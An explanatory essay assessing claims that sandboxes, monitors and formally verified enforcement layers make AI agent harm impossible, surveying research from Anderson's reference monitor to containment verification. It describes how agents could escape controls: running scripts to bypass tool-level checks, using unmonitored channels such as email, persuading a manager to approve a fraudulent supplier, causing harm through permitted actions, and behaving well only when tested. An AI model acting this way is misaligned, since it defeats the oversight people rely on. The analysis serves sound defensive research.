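# Overconfidence in claims that external enforcement makes AI misbehavior impossible

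## What it means to say that outside controls make AI harm impossible

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, sending messages or moving money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and adds that the inner workings of AI models remain poorly understood. Developers therefore surround agents with controls that do not depend on understanding the model. Some developers and some researchers in formal verification (the field that proves properties of programs mathematically) go further and hold that good enough outside controls make harmful behavior impossible, whatever the AI is like inside.

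### From a request to an effect

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a surrounding program that gives the model a list of tools and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, say to open a file, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) adds to this loop a planning stage and a memory from which the agent retrieves what it stored earlier.

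An agent's tools determine what it can affect. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 deployed agents. The coding agents edit files and run terminal commands, the browser agents click and type on web pages, and many of the agents sold to businesses update customer records.

Outside controls operate between an AI agent's request to act and the effect of that request. The enforcement layer is the software, hardware and procedures that determine which of the agent's actions take effect. The policy is the set of written rules that the enforcement layer applies to each action.

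Most enforcement layers start with a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent's code can reach only chosen files, services and networks. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, from an approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask before acting. Permission rules are more specific. For example, the network rules in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* allow traffic to expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Filters inspect content, such as a web page the agent has just fetched, and estimate whether something is wrong with it. Many filters are themselves AI models. Human approval requires a person to review an action before the agent takes it, although a machine can do this too. In the Auto-review feature that OpenAI describes, a separate Codex agent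 decides whether to approve requests to act outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes sandboxes and network limits, which set a hard boundary on what an agent can reach, from training and model-based filters, which shape only what it tends to do. Claims that harm is impossible are about the hard boundary, and many products have no documented one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found public documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for 9 of its 30 agents, and no documented guardrails at all for another 9.

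For example, a small company might use an AI agent for office work. The agent is allowed to read files in one folder and pay approved suppliers, with a limit of 500 euros per payment and 20 payments a day, or 10,000 euros a day in total. It does not have the bank password. Instead, it sends each payment request to a program that checks whether the supplier is on the approved list, the amount is within the limit, and fewer than 20 payments have been made that day. The program then forwards the order to the bank or refuses it. A second program checks that every file request stays inside the folder. Both programs are part of the enforcement layer, and so are the managers who can edit the supplier list and the limits.

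### The reference monitor

The idea behind the payment program is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on one shared computer, for users with different clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out an expert panel's plan for doing this. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run programs on the machine. An AI agent is in much the same position, since its owner has deliberately given it access.

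The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to use any data, program or device against a list of what that program or its user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter it can switch it off. It must always be invoked, because any program that skips the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

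Anderson showed that one product failed these demanding tests. The hardware of a Honeywell computer of the time confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that restriction turned off. The operating system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely. Anderson thought a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system.

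In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed complete mediation, the requirement for constant checking, among its design principles. The requirement covers startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For an AI agent, complete mediation requires every effect the AI has on the world to pass through the enforcement layer.

That condition is hard to meet. The payment program mediates the office agent's payments only if the bank accepts orders through no other channel the agent can reach. If the agent also has an email account and a clerk at the bank acts on emailed instructions, the agent has a second way to move money, and even a complete check of the payment program's code would not reveal it.

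Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, found the same weakness in defenses that check only an agent's declared tools. The agent can escape these checks by writing and running a script, so complete mediation becomes an assumption about how the system is set up. Their own monitor, Kairos, works at the boundary of a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), where tool calls and the agent's scripts both become the same file and network operations. They still have to assume that the monitored channels are the only ones. They also leave out harm from the agent's reply text alone, a large omission because a person may act on the reply.

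### The claim as an inference

As an argument, the strong claim goes like this. Let the agent send any requests at all, in any order and for any motive. No serious harm will follow, provided that:

1. the control works as designed, so that nothing takes effect unless the policy permits it;
2. the policy forbids every relevant harm;
3. nobody who can change the control is led to misuse that power;
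4. the permitted actions do no serious harm in sum.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If the control works and nobody has loosened it, every action that takes effect is one the original policy allows. If the policy has no gaps, none of those actions is harmful on its own, and the last premise rules out harm from the actions combined. None of the premises concerns the model's goals or training, which is why the conclusion can hold "whatever the AI is like inside". The premise that the control works includes complete mediation, meaning that every action is checked, because a program can decide correctly on every request it receives while other actions take effect unchecked.

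Each premise, if false, allows a different kind of failure, and all of them can happen with the office agent. The control can have a bug. For example, the payment program loses its daily count when it restarts, and a 21st payment goes out. The agent can also cause a harm the rules did not foresee, such as copying an employee's medical details from the folder into the reference line of a payment, where the supplier reads them. It can persuade a person to lift the control, as when it writes a convincing note about a new supplier and a manager adds a fraudster's account to the approved list. Finally, it can cause in-bounds harm, which is damage from actions that the policy correctly allows individually. For example, it orders and pays for small deliveries, day after day, that the company has no use for.

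Recent systems show how much the claim depends on each premise. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for coding agents that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records what the command does, translates the record into abstract actions such as "copy" or "upload", and applies the policy before any change takes effect. Because it tracks where sensitive data has gone, it can allow an upload of a report and later refuse the identical command if the agent has since copied a confidential file into that report.

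Parts of Tether are verified, meaning that a machine-checked proof shows they meet a specification under stated assumptions. A specification is a precise statement, usually in formal logic, of what a system must do or never do. The trusted base is everything unproved that must be right for the guarantee to hold. In Tether, it includes the core of the operating system, the recording layer, the network proxy and the translation into abstract actions. When Sistla and colleagues set an AI attacker on an early version, 40% of its attacks succeeded. They traced bypasses to gaps in the unproved part that observes and translates commands, fixed the gaps, and reduced the success rate to zero by the third version.

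A control without bugs still enforces only the rules it has. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a monitor that has a verified core and, like the payment program, enforces quotas. In their running example, an agent may send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. The original policy required the outgoing text to be labeled "public", so unrelated public text could also go to Alice. A further rule required the text to come from an approved redaction step, but an attacker's text passed through that step still qualified, and stopping it took another rule. The proofs were sound throughout, but as Shivakumar and colleagues write, the monitor "cannot enforce the missing rule". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates validation, which means checking whether the specified properties are the desirable ones, from verification,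 which means checking whether the system has them.

The premise about people is also old. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara can access file X. Answering that requires checking O'Hara's permissions, whether O'Hara can change them, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. In a company, that chain ends with people, who read messages and can be wrong. Agenra's monitor confirms that an approval exists and that the agent uses it only once, but it cannot confirm that the reviewer judged well.

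In-bounds harm overlaps with gaps in the rules, since a perfect policy would forbid harmful combinations of actions too. The limit of 20 payments a day is itself a rule about a combination. But such rules also stop ordinary work, because legitimate work and the first step of an attack often look alike, as Hempel and colleagues point out. A strict version of Kairos, which refused every action it could not verify as acceptable under its policy, completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks, against 82.7% for an agent with no defense. Sistla and colleagues classify 28.2% of the recorded runs in one of their two benchmarks, and 22.1% in the other, as beyond any formal runtime monitor, because only reading the content could reveal what the agent was doing. Their example is malicious edits to code in a file that the agent may edit.

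The AI's character therefore still matters. An honest agent and a scheming one face the same payment program, but the scheming one is more likely to write the convincing note to the manager or pick the most damaging set of permitted payments. For the claim to hold regardless of the AI's character, the premises about people and permitted actions must hold against the worst agent that might turn up.

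### Four strengths of claim

"This agent can't do any damage" can mean at least four things, and they call for very different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a control makes harm less likely. Anthropic reports success rates for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. On one benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the defense. A low success rate is therefore of little use without knowing how many attempts the attacker gets.

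A developer may instead report that tests showed no harm. Anderson wrote that if a team of hired attackers fails to break in, one can say only that the system's security is unknown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behavior in AI, and that the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible. Tether's headline result, that it blocked 100% of attacks, is this kind of evidence. It covers 344 recorded attacks, all made up of actions that the system could trace.

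A still stronger claim is that a harm cannot occur if listed assumptions hold. Hempel and colleagues make a claim of this kind about what they call confinement: whatever the agent does, every effect that leaves its environment passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. They assume that there are no other channels, that the company hosting the model does not collude with the attacker, and that the host computer and the monitor work correctly. This is a real guarantee, but it does not rule out harm, because the monitor could release the wrong effects. They call releasing the right ones authorization, and expressly do not guarantee it. They measured it on a standard benchmark, where Kairos cut the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The paper thus contains both a conditional guarantee and a reduction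 in likelihood, and a careless summary could easily present both as guarantees.

The unconditional claim that harm is impossible requires all four premises to be actually true, and a proof about software supports only the part of them that someone has written down as a specification. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a narrow concentration on mechanisms that are "logically impossible to defeat" may breed false confidence in the system as a whole. The developer of the payment program might well prove that it never forwards a 21st payment in one day. That proof would be useful, but the clerk at the bank could still be acting on the agent's emails.

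## The case for proved controls that hold whatever the AI does

The most serious defenders of the strong claim rest it on mathematical proof, because a valid proof covers every case its assumptions describe, not just the cases somebody tested. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set out the most ambitious version in *Provably safe systems*. They want controls that would hold against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, even if that AI is hostile and as skilled at breaking into computers as the best human hackers.

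### No intelligence can prove a falsehood

Finding a formal proof can be extremely hard, because a proof is a string of symbols and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Checking one is easy, because a program called a proof checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath system that takes about 300 lines of Python, few enough for a person to read. Even a brilliant and malicious AGI cannot make a correct checker accept a proof of a false statement.

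This suggests a division of labor in which people write the specification and the AI writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification. The checker then accepts or rejects the pair. Nobody has to trust the AI, or even understand its proof. The technique, called proof-carrying code, goes back to George Necula's 1998 thesis, and Tegmark and Omohundro extend it to machines. They propose hardware that runs code only if it has a valid proof, and "provable contracts", under which secure hardware checks a specification before a device acts. A DNA synthesizer would not start, and a drone would not take off, without a proof of safety.

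They also expect AGI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the small groups who now control dangerous equipment, so they want contracts to replace those groups' discretion. But somebody has to be able to change the contracts. They propose a further layer of contracts to govern changes, which might, for example, set a voting procedure for updates. An AGI could still try to persuade the voters.

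Their subtitle calls proof the only path, and they defend this with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AGI may well find that way. This is right for a finite machine that someone has described completely, but it doesn't show that an AGI could find the violation in practice. For example, a lucky guess would open any system locked with a 256-bit key. Nobody can prove that such a break-in is impossible, but it is so unlikely that nobody needs to. Much of the best security in use relies on break-ins being extremely unlikely, without proof that they are impossible.

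The weak point is the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro think some specifications are easy to write, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They later mention that for 15 years the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". A launch computer could have had this code even with a flawless proof that it would never fire without the correct one.

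Tegmark has since changed the proposal, suggesting in the 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI* that the most powerful AI systems not be deployed at all. Instead, these systems would discover new algorithms and write them as verified software for people to run, which Tegmark calls "vericoding". Given a human-written specification, AI systems produced a program with a valid proof in 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, 44% in Rust, a general-purpose language, and 27% in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

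Vericoding suits jobs with a clear specification much better than jobs without one. Tegmark's example is an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, where engineers can state precisely what counts as arriving. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described an earlier, simpler demonstration in which a small neural network learned to add binary numbers. An automated tool extracted Python code from the network, and a Dafny proof established that the code adds all numbers correctly. Nobody has a specification comparable to the agreed definition of addition for the work of an office agent that reads files, answers letters and decides which supplies to order.

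### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the idea a more careful form. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 coauthors. A guaranteed safe system, by their definition, comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
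- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies a checkable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs, but it need not be absolute. It can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, it can be an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate with more computation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution by allowing for more outcomes than can really happen.

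The case against relying on tests is strong. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they learn that automated cars give way. An AI that recognizes a test can behave well only during tests, and more testing of the same kind would not reveal this.

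Dalrymple and colleagues compare this approach to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good one, but it supports a more modest conclusion than impossibility, because some bridges still fall even though engineers made them at least sixty times safer.

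Most of the difficulty lies in the world model. The office agent's payments need only a small model, in which the bank pays an order if and only if the payment program forwards it. A guarantee that the agent never harms an employee needs formal definitions of harm and causation, plus a model of what people do with the information they receive. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalize in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or defining harm separately for each setting.

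### An unbreakable guard for rules that people must supply

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses much more absolute language. It assumes an adversarial AI that has "infinite intelligence", wants a catastrophe and knows the source code of every component. The paper places a rule enforcement module, a small program on a separate device, between this AI and the machinery it controls. The module checks each command against written rules and replaces a forbidden command with a safe one or with none. Digital signatures protect the module and the rules, so the device won't load either if it has been altered. The signing keys stay inside offline hardware.

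The proof assumes that the AI and the critical system run on physically separate devices, that the AI attacks only through software and networks and never by tampering with hardware, and that people can write rules that, if fully enforced, would keep the critical system from threatening society.

The rest of the proof is short. Valid signatures show that the device is running the module its developers signed, with the rules the rule-makers signed. By definition, the module applies those rules correctly to every command. By assumption, any command the rules let through, whether unchanged or corrected, is acceptable. So every command that reaches the machinery is acceptable, whatever the AI requested.

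The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption about rules. Formally, the assumption is that some set of rules exists under which every corrected command is acceptable in every state. Wang and colleagues then treat the rules that officials signed as that set. They are open about this and call the completeness of the rules a non-technical question outside their scope. But cryptography protects a bad rule as well as a good one. In terms of the inference set out earlier, they prove that nobody has swapped the policy but only assume that it forbids every relevant harm.

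Cryptography also doesn't justify the phrase "infinite intelligence." They calculate that trying every 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10^47 years, even if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor. But that calculation covers only guessing, and the signature schemes they name are secure only if no fast method of breaking them exists. Nobody has proved this, and a large enough quantum computer would break all three by a known method.

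The main experiment was small and did not include an adversary. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, planned routes across grid maps with blocked squares. Without the module, it succeeded on 90% of the 3×3 maps, 70% of the 5×5 maps and 10% of the 7×7 maps. With the module it always succeeded, because the module returned each illegal move with feedback until the model proposed a legal one. The experiment shows that a rule checker can correct a planner that makes mistakes but isn't trying to evade the rules. Separate trials confirmed that the device would not load an altered module and prevented another program from accessing the controls.

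### Containment verification, step by step

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) comes closest, of the work cited here, to a working proof about AI agents. Moon and Varshney verify the agent framework, the program around the model that turns its output into actions.

They begin by representing the AI in Dafny as a procedure with no body. The proof can rely only on the type of value the procedure returns, so it has to work for every value of that type. Programmers call this "havoc". It represents a scheming AI and an honest one the same way, as a procedure that returns an action.

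The type is a fixed list of kinds of action, each with its details. For the office agent it might contain "read this file" and "pay this supplier this amount". An agent with only those two options cannot even request a change to the supplier list. A shorter, more specific list gives a stronger guarantee. Moon and Varshney warn that if a framework offers a general command line as an action, the guarantee only limits the agent to whatever that command line can do.

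Every action then produces a boundary event, which is either an effect on the outside world or, if the framework rejects the action, an event with no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state before the step (s), the action (a), the event (e) and the state afterwards (s′). For the payment program, Π might require that if e is a forwarded payment, the supplier is on the list in s, the amount is at most 500 euros, and the day's count in s′ is one higher than in s and no more than 20. Because the condition includes the state, it can limit sequences of actions as well as single ones.

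Real code is too messy for a direct proof of Π, so the proof uses two descriptions of the framework. The abstract model is a simple machine that plainly obeys the policy. The concrete model follows the framework's actual operation. A refinement connects the two by specifying which abstract states match which concrete states, and likewise for events. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- Start: the two initial states match.
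- Step: whenever the states match and the concrete model takes a step on some action, the abstract model can take a step on the same action that leads to a matching event and a matching state.
- Transfer: if the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching concrete step obeys the concrete policy.

In the payment example, the abstract model could be a counter that stops at 20, while the concrete program stores payments in a database and counts the day's entries. The states match when the number of entries equals the counter. Suppose the program has the bug described earlier and loses its count when it restarts. The entries and the counter then disagree, so the step condition fails and Dafny rejects the proof, but only if somebody included restarts among the program's possible steps.

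The soundness theorem has two assumptions: the abstract model obeys its policy at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and the concrete model refines the abstract one. If both hold, the concrete model obeys its own policy at every step, whatever chooses the actions.

The proof starts with any run of the concrete model. The start condition gives a matching abstract state, and applying the step condition repeatedly builds an abstract run with exactly the same actions. The abstract model is safe for all sequences of actions, so this abstract run is safe, and by the transfer condition the concrete run is safe too. For a particular framework, Dafny checks both assumptions by machine.

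The theorem covers only events in a model. A separate corollary extends it to the world by assuming effect exclusivity, which means that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears in the model as an event. This assumption is the same as complete mediation, and Dafny cannot check it. If the model has no event for the emails that the bank's clerk acts on, the assumption is false and the corollary does not apply, even though the theorem is still true of the model.

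### A safety condition that could never fail

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a minimal open-source framework for building agent workflows. Its interface has four types of action. The policy lets the agent read only from paths under a chosen workspace folder, call only approved tools and take no more than a set number of steps.

Two of Anthropic's language models did the formal work, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploring the code and Claude Opus 4.7 writing the specifications and proofs. The four runs covered two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. The runs are a small-scale example of what Tegmark and Omohundro forecast in 2023, that AI would soon take over much of the labor of verification.

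An AI that writes a specification while looking at the code may just describe what the code already does, which would make the proof meaningless. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property, and also ran the process with the code visible for comparison. They checked that every specification was well-formed, that a version with the content of the proof removed failed, and that a version with a planted error failed.

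The document workflow got past all three. Its sensitive action is adding a document to the list of documents read, which it should do only for approved documents. However, the template the model had to fill in had fields for things like file paths and tool calls, but none for documents. When the code was hidden, the model treated each document as a tool call and proved that every one was on the approved list, which was the right property under an odd name. When the code was visible, the model distinguished documents from tool calls, left the list of tool calls empty, and proved that every tool call on the empty list was approved.

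That statement is vacuously true, as is any statement about all the members of an empty list. It did not restrict which documents the agent read. Dafny still accepted the proof, and the specification still passed the checks, because the checks examined a different part of the proof.

This happened with one workflow, in the comparison mode, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. But it shows that a system can be called "verified" even though nobody is checking its critical action. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that every safety condition applies to something that can happen, which would have caught the empty list.

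It would not catch a condition that applies to real cases but is subtly wrong. PocketFlow's file condition may be an example. Dafny proves that each recorded path starts with the path of the workspace folder. If the workspace contains a shortcut to a file stored elsewhere, the shortcut's path also starts that way. Whether the agent can then read the outside file depends on code and settings that the condition does not cover.

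### What the theorem leaves out

Moon and Varshney say their theorem does not cover effects that bypass the interface, such as a direct call to Python or an open network connection. It also does not cover concurrency, timing, hardware faults, or bugs in Python and the operating system. The proof is about a model of the framework, and at those levels nothing formal connects the model to the running program. When they tested the running program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events, but ordinary testing like this cannot prove that it always will.

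The trusted base includes the policy, the definitions of which states and events match, the code that turns the model's raw text into a typed action, and Dafny with its compiler. A later section covers errors in verified software and proof checkers. Moon and Varshney recommend running a sandbox underneath to limit the damage from bugs. They add that production sandboxes are unverified, and mention a Linux kernel flaw that existed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed in April 2026.

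Containment verification excludes truthfulness, deception and manipulation by design, because it checks the form of an action and not the meaning of its text. It therefore does not cover the office agent's convincing note about a new supplier. Of the four premises behind the strong claim, it supports the first, that the control works as designed, except for complete mediation. It does not support the other three, which concern policy gaps, people and permitted actions.

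### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objected to the whole idea of proving things about real-world harm. We have nothing like complete symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology. Even if we did, it would be hard to get data about the starting conditions accurate enough for a strong guarantee. Dickson found it puzzling that leading advocates had mostly dismissed limitations that engineers have understood for decades.

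The payment program easily withstands this objection, but the DNA synthesizer doesn't, because proving that a DNA sequence is safe would require a formal account of everything it might do, directly or indirectly, in a human body.

Omohundro replied to Dickson, agreeing with most of the specific points but drawing a different conclusion. He argued that known physics already covers everyday phenomena, that engineers have formal models of their own fields, and that researchers are translating those models into languages such as Lean. Engineers can also design new systems with proof in mind, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. (This is also the usual response to undecidability, discussed in the next section.) He added that verified systems are rare today because people find proofs laborious, and that AI will make proofs easy to produce.

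The point about cost remains convincing, but the point about physics is much less so. People can know the laws that govern atoms and still be unable to predict what a particular molecule will do in a patient, and accurate data is still hard to get. Designing a machine for proof makes it easier to prove things about the machine, but not about the cells and people it affects, because nobody designed those.

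Dalrymple gave a better answer in 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening*. A world model in this sense has to support proofs that the probability of some bad event is below a limit, but it doesn't have to be a simulator that can predict the weather in 15 years. Simple facts, such as how much energy a system contains, are sometimes enough for such a proof. For biological threats, Dalrymple would verify that a factory of robots can make only protective masks, rather than try to verify that a genetic sequence is harmless. This gives up on the DNA synthesizer that requires a proof of safety, but it makes the proposal far more believable.

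Self-driving cars provide an example of this kind of narrowing. One of Wang and colleagues' rules limits the steering angle according to the car's speed. If the AI outputs a larger angle, the module substitutes the maximum. Proving that the wheels never receive an angle above the maximum requires no theory of harm, and the proof holds for any AI driver, however malicious.

A proof that the car will not skid also needs a model of the tires, the load and the road. Dalrymple and colleagues advise modeling the world cautiously, so engineers might assume worse grip than the car will normally have. The car then corners more slowly than it could, but the guarantee holds on every road no more slippery than assumed. A rule about braking for obstacles works similarly, but it also depends on the sensors detecting the obstacle.

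Such guarantees are worth having, but they fall far short of showing that the car cannot hurt anyone. The AI could drift into the oncoming lane without exceeding the steering limit, and a strict limit could prevent a swerve that would have saved someone. The approach also doesn't carry over neatly to the office agent, because much of the harm it could do lies in what it writes, and writing has no equivalent of a maximum steering angle.

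### How a conditional theorem becomes "impossible"

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of approaches, but thinks that many papers "substantially over-claim". This complaint is compatible with everything proved in the works discussed here. They do overclaim, mostly in summaries that go beyond what the theorems prove.

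Tegmark and Omohundro's paper lists several unsolved problems. One is how to measure and limit the errors that arise from treating a physical device as if it were a computation. Another is tampering, where they concede that an adversary who expends enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. In the 2023 talk about the same paper, Tegmark described the goal as harm "being impossible according to the laws of physics". That description leaves out the unsolved problems. It also replaces the paper's goal of making it impossible for a system to violate its contract, which would make harm impossible only if the contract ruled out every harm.

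In their abstract, Wang and colleagues state that their mechanism is infeasible to break under a defined threat model and standard cryptographic assumptions. In their conclusion, they describe a mechanism "that AI must obey and humans can fully control", without conditions. Someone who read only the conclusion would not learn that they had assumed adequate rules.

Moon and Varshney are more careful, but their work would still be easy to misreport. Their subtitle is "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment", and in a table ranking methods by the strongest guarantee they can reach, only containment verification is marked "universal". The word is accurate in their sense, since the theorem covers every action that the interface can express, but it doesn't cover every harm or every route to the outside world. They also argue that a policy can control irreversible financial actions and leaks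 of sensitive data, because both reduce to boundary actions. A policy can block payments to unknown suppliers, but one that checks only the supplier, the amount and the count would still let through medical details in a payment's reference line. They close by stating that a verified containment layer "is not a complete safety solution", which is worth quoting alongside the subtitle.

### Where the British program stands now

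The most prominent attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice has also narrowed its aims. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a program that Dalrymple founded, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

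Ammann, the program's new director, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that this changed because AI advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The agency moved £18 million that it had reserved for training specialized AI into general tools for modeling and proof. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the capabilities this money was meant to develop would probably soon arrive anyway. The agency also canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It now has eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The program ends in late 2027.

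The new focus has good precedent in an earlier US military research program, which Ammann cites. The program's verified components, including an operating system core, withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter. Proofs about software have a record of success, which proofs about harm in general lack.

Dalrymple, now an adviser to the program, still believes strict containment is technically possible. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said engineers could build containers that even a superintelligence could not escape for at least another 20 or 30 years. The AI inside would work only on problems with a single correct answer, so it would have no freedom to hide anything in its output. To get a single answer, people would add perhaps 50 tie-breaking criteria to each specification. Dalrymple estimates that such tasks generate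 5 to 12% of GDP. Dalrymple no longer expects companies and governments to accept these limits.

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce and AI systems write more of them, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The program is funding tools to help with these audits, such as ones that reveal hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and AI would assist too. Ammann's plan assumes that nobody needs to trust the AI blindly, but it lists as an open question how much the benefit will depend on the AI being aligned and reliable.

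## What theorems show cannot be guaranteed

Mathematicians can also prove that a guarantee is impossible. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle. Many journalists took this to mean that nobody could design a complex AI without unintended consequences. The theorem is correct, but it is narrower than the title suggests and does not apply to a control like the office agent's payment program.

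### No program can judge every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, D, existed. A programmer could then write a program G that runs D on G's own code, then runs forever if D's answer is "stops" and stops if D's answer is "runs forever". D is wrong about G either way, so D cannot exist.

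Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain property of behavior and others don't, no single method can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the simple example that no general method can identify which programs add one to their input. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text. A checker can easily find out, for example, whether a program contains the word "delete".

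The proof turns a test for any such property into a solution to the halting problem. In the version in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), we take a property that a program lacks if it runs forever without producing anything, and some program q that has the property. To learn whether program x stops on input w, we write a new program that first runs x on w and then does whatever q does. If x stops, the new program behaves like q and has the property. If x never stops, the new program never gets to q and lacks it. A test for the property would therefore reveal whether x stops. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.)

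Alfonseca and colleagues apply this argument to harm. They define a function Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running program R on input D would harm humans and "false" otherwise, and a function Control(R, D), which blocks the run if it would harm humans and allows it otherwise. They then construct a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I, harmlessly and in isolation, and then executes a routine that harms people. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if and only if T halts on I. A Harm function that was right about every program would solve the halting problem, so no such Harm function can exist, and no such Control function can either.

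"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" extends a result about programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. Its definition of containment matters even more, because a machine counts as containable only if some control blocks it when it would do harm "and allows it otherwise". Switching the computer off prevents all harm but does not count, because it also blocks harmless runs. The paper therefore proves that no control can block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. It concludes that people will have to accept some small rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true, but all of those errors could be refusals of harmless programs.

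In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) extend the argument to AI agents that ask a computer to run programs. They call a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones, and prove that no guardrail is both. A finite blacklist is not even sound, because infinitely many different programs do the same dangerous thing. A whitelist is also unsound if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can give the interpreter a dangerous program as data.

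This is a serious limit on guarding a coding agent that has a general command line. It does not apply to the payment check, because the office agent submits a supplier and an amount, and the payment program can look both up without predicting what any program will do.

### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

The best-known reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. It points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers who cannot judge arbitrary programs can still choose to write programs that are easy to verify. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI is uncontainable, concedes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

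Alfonseca and colleagues had considered this reply and rejected it. They argued that a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change has to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input, while verification works only for much more restricted software. CSER answered that an AI could be engineered not to run arbitrary subroutines. Coding agents now routinely write and run arbitrary programs, which supports Alfonseca and colleagues on that point. But the reply works much better for the enforcement layer than for the AI, because a small program that compares a payment with a list can be verified without verifying the language model.

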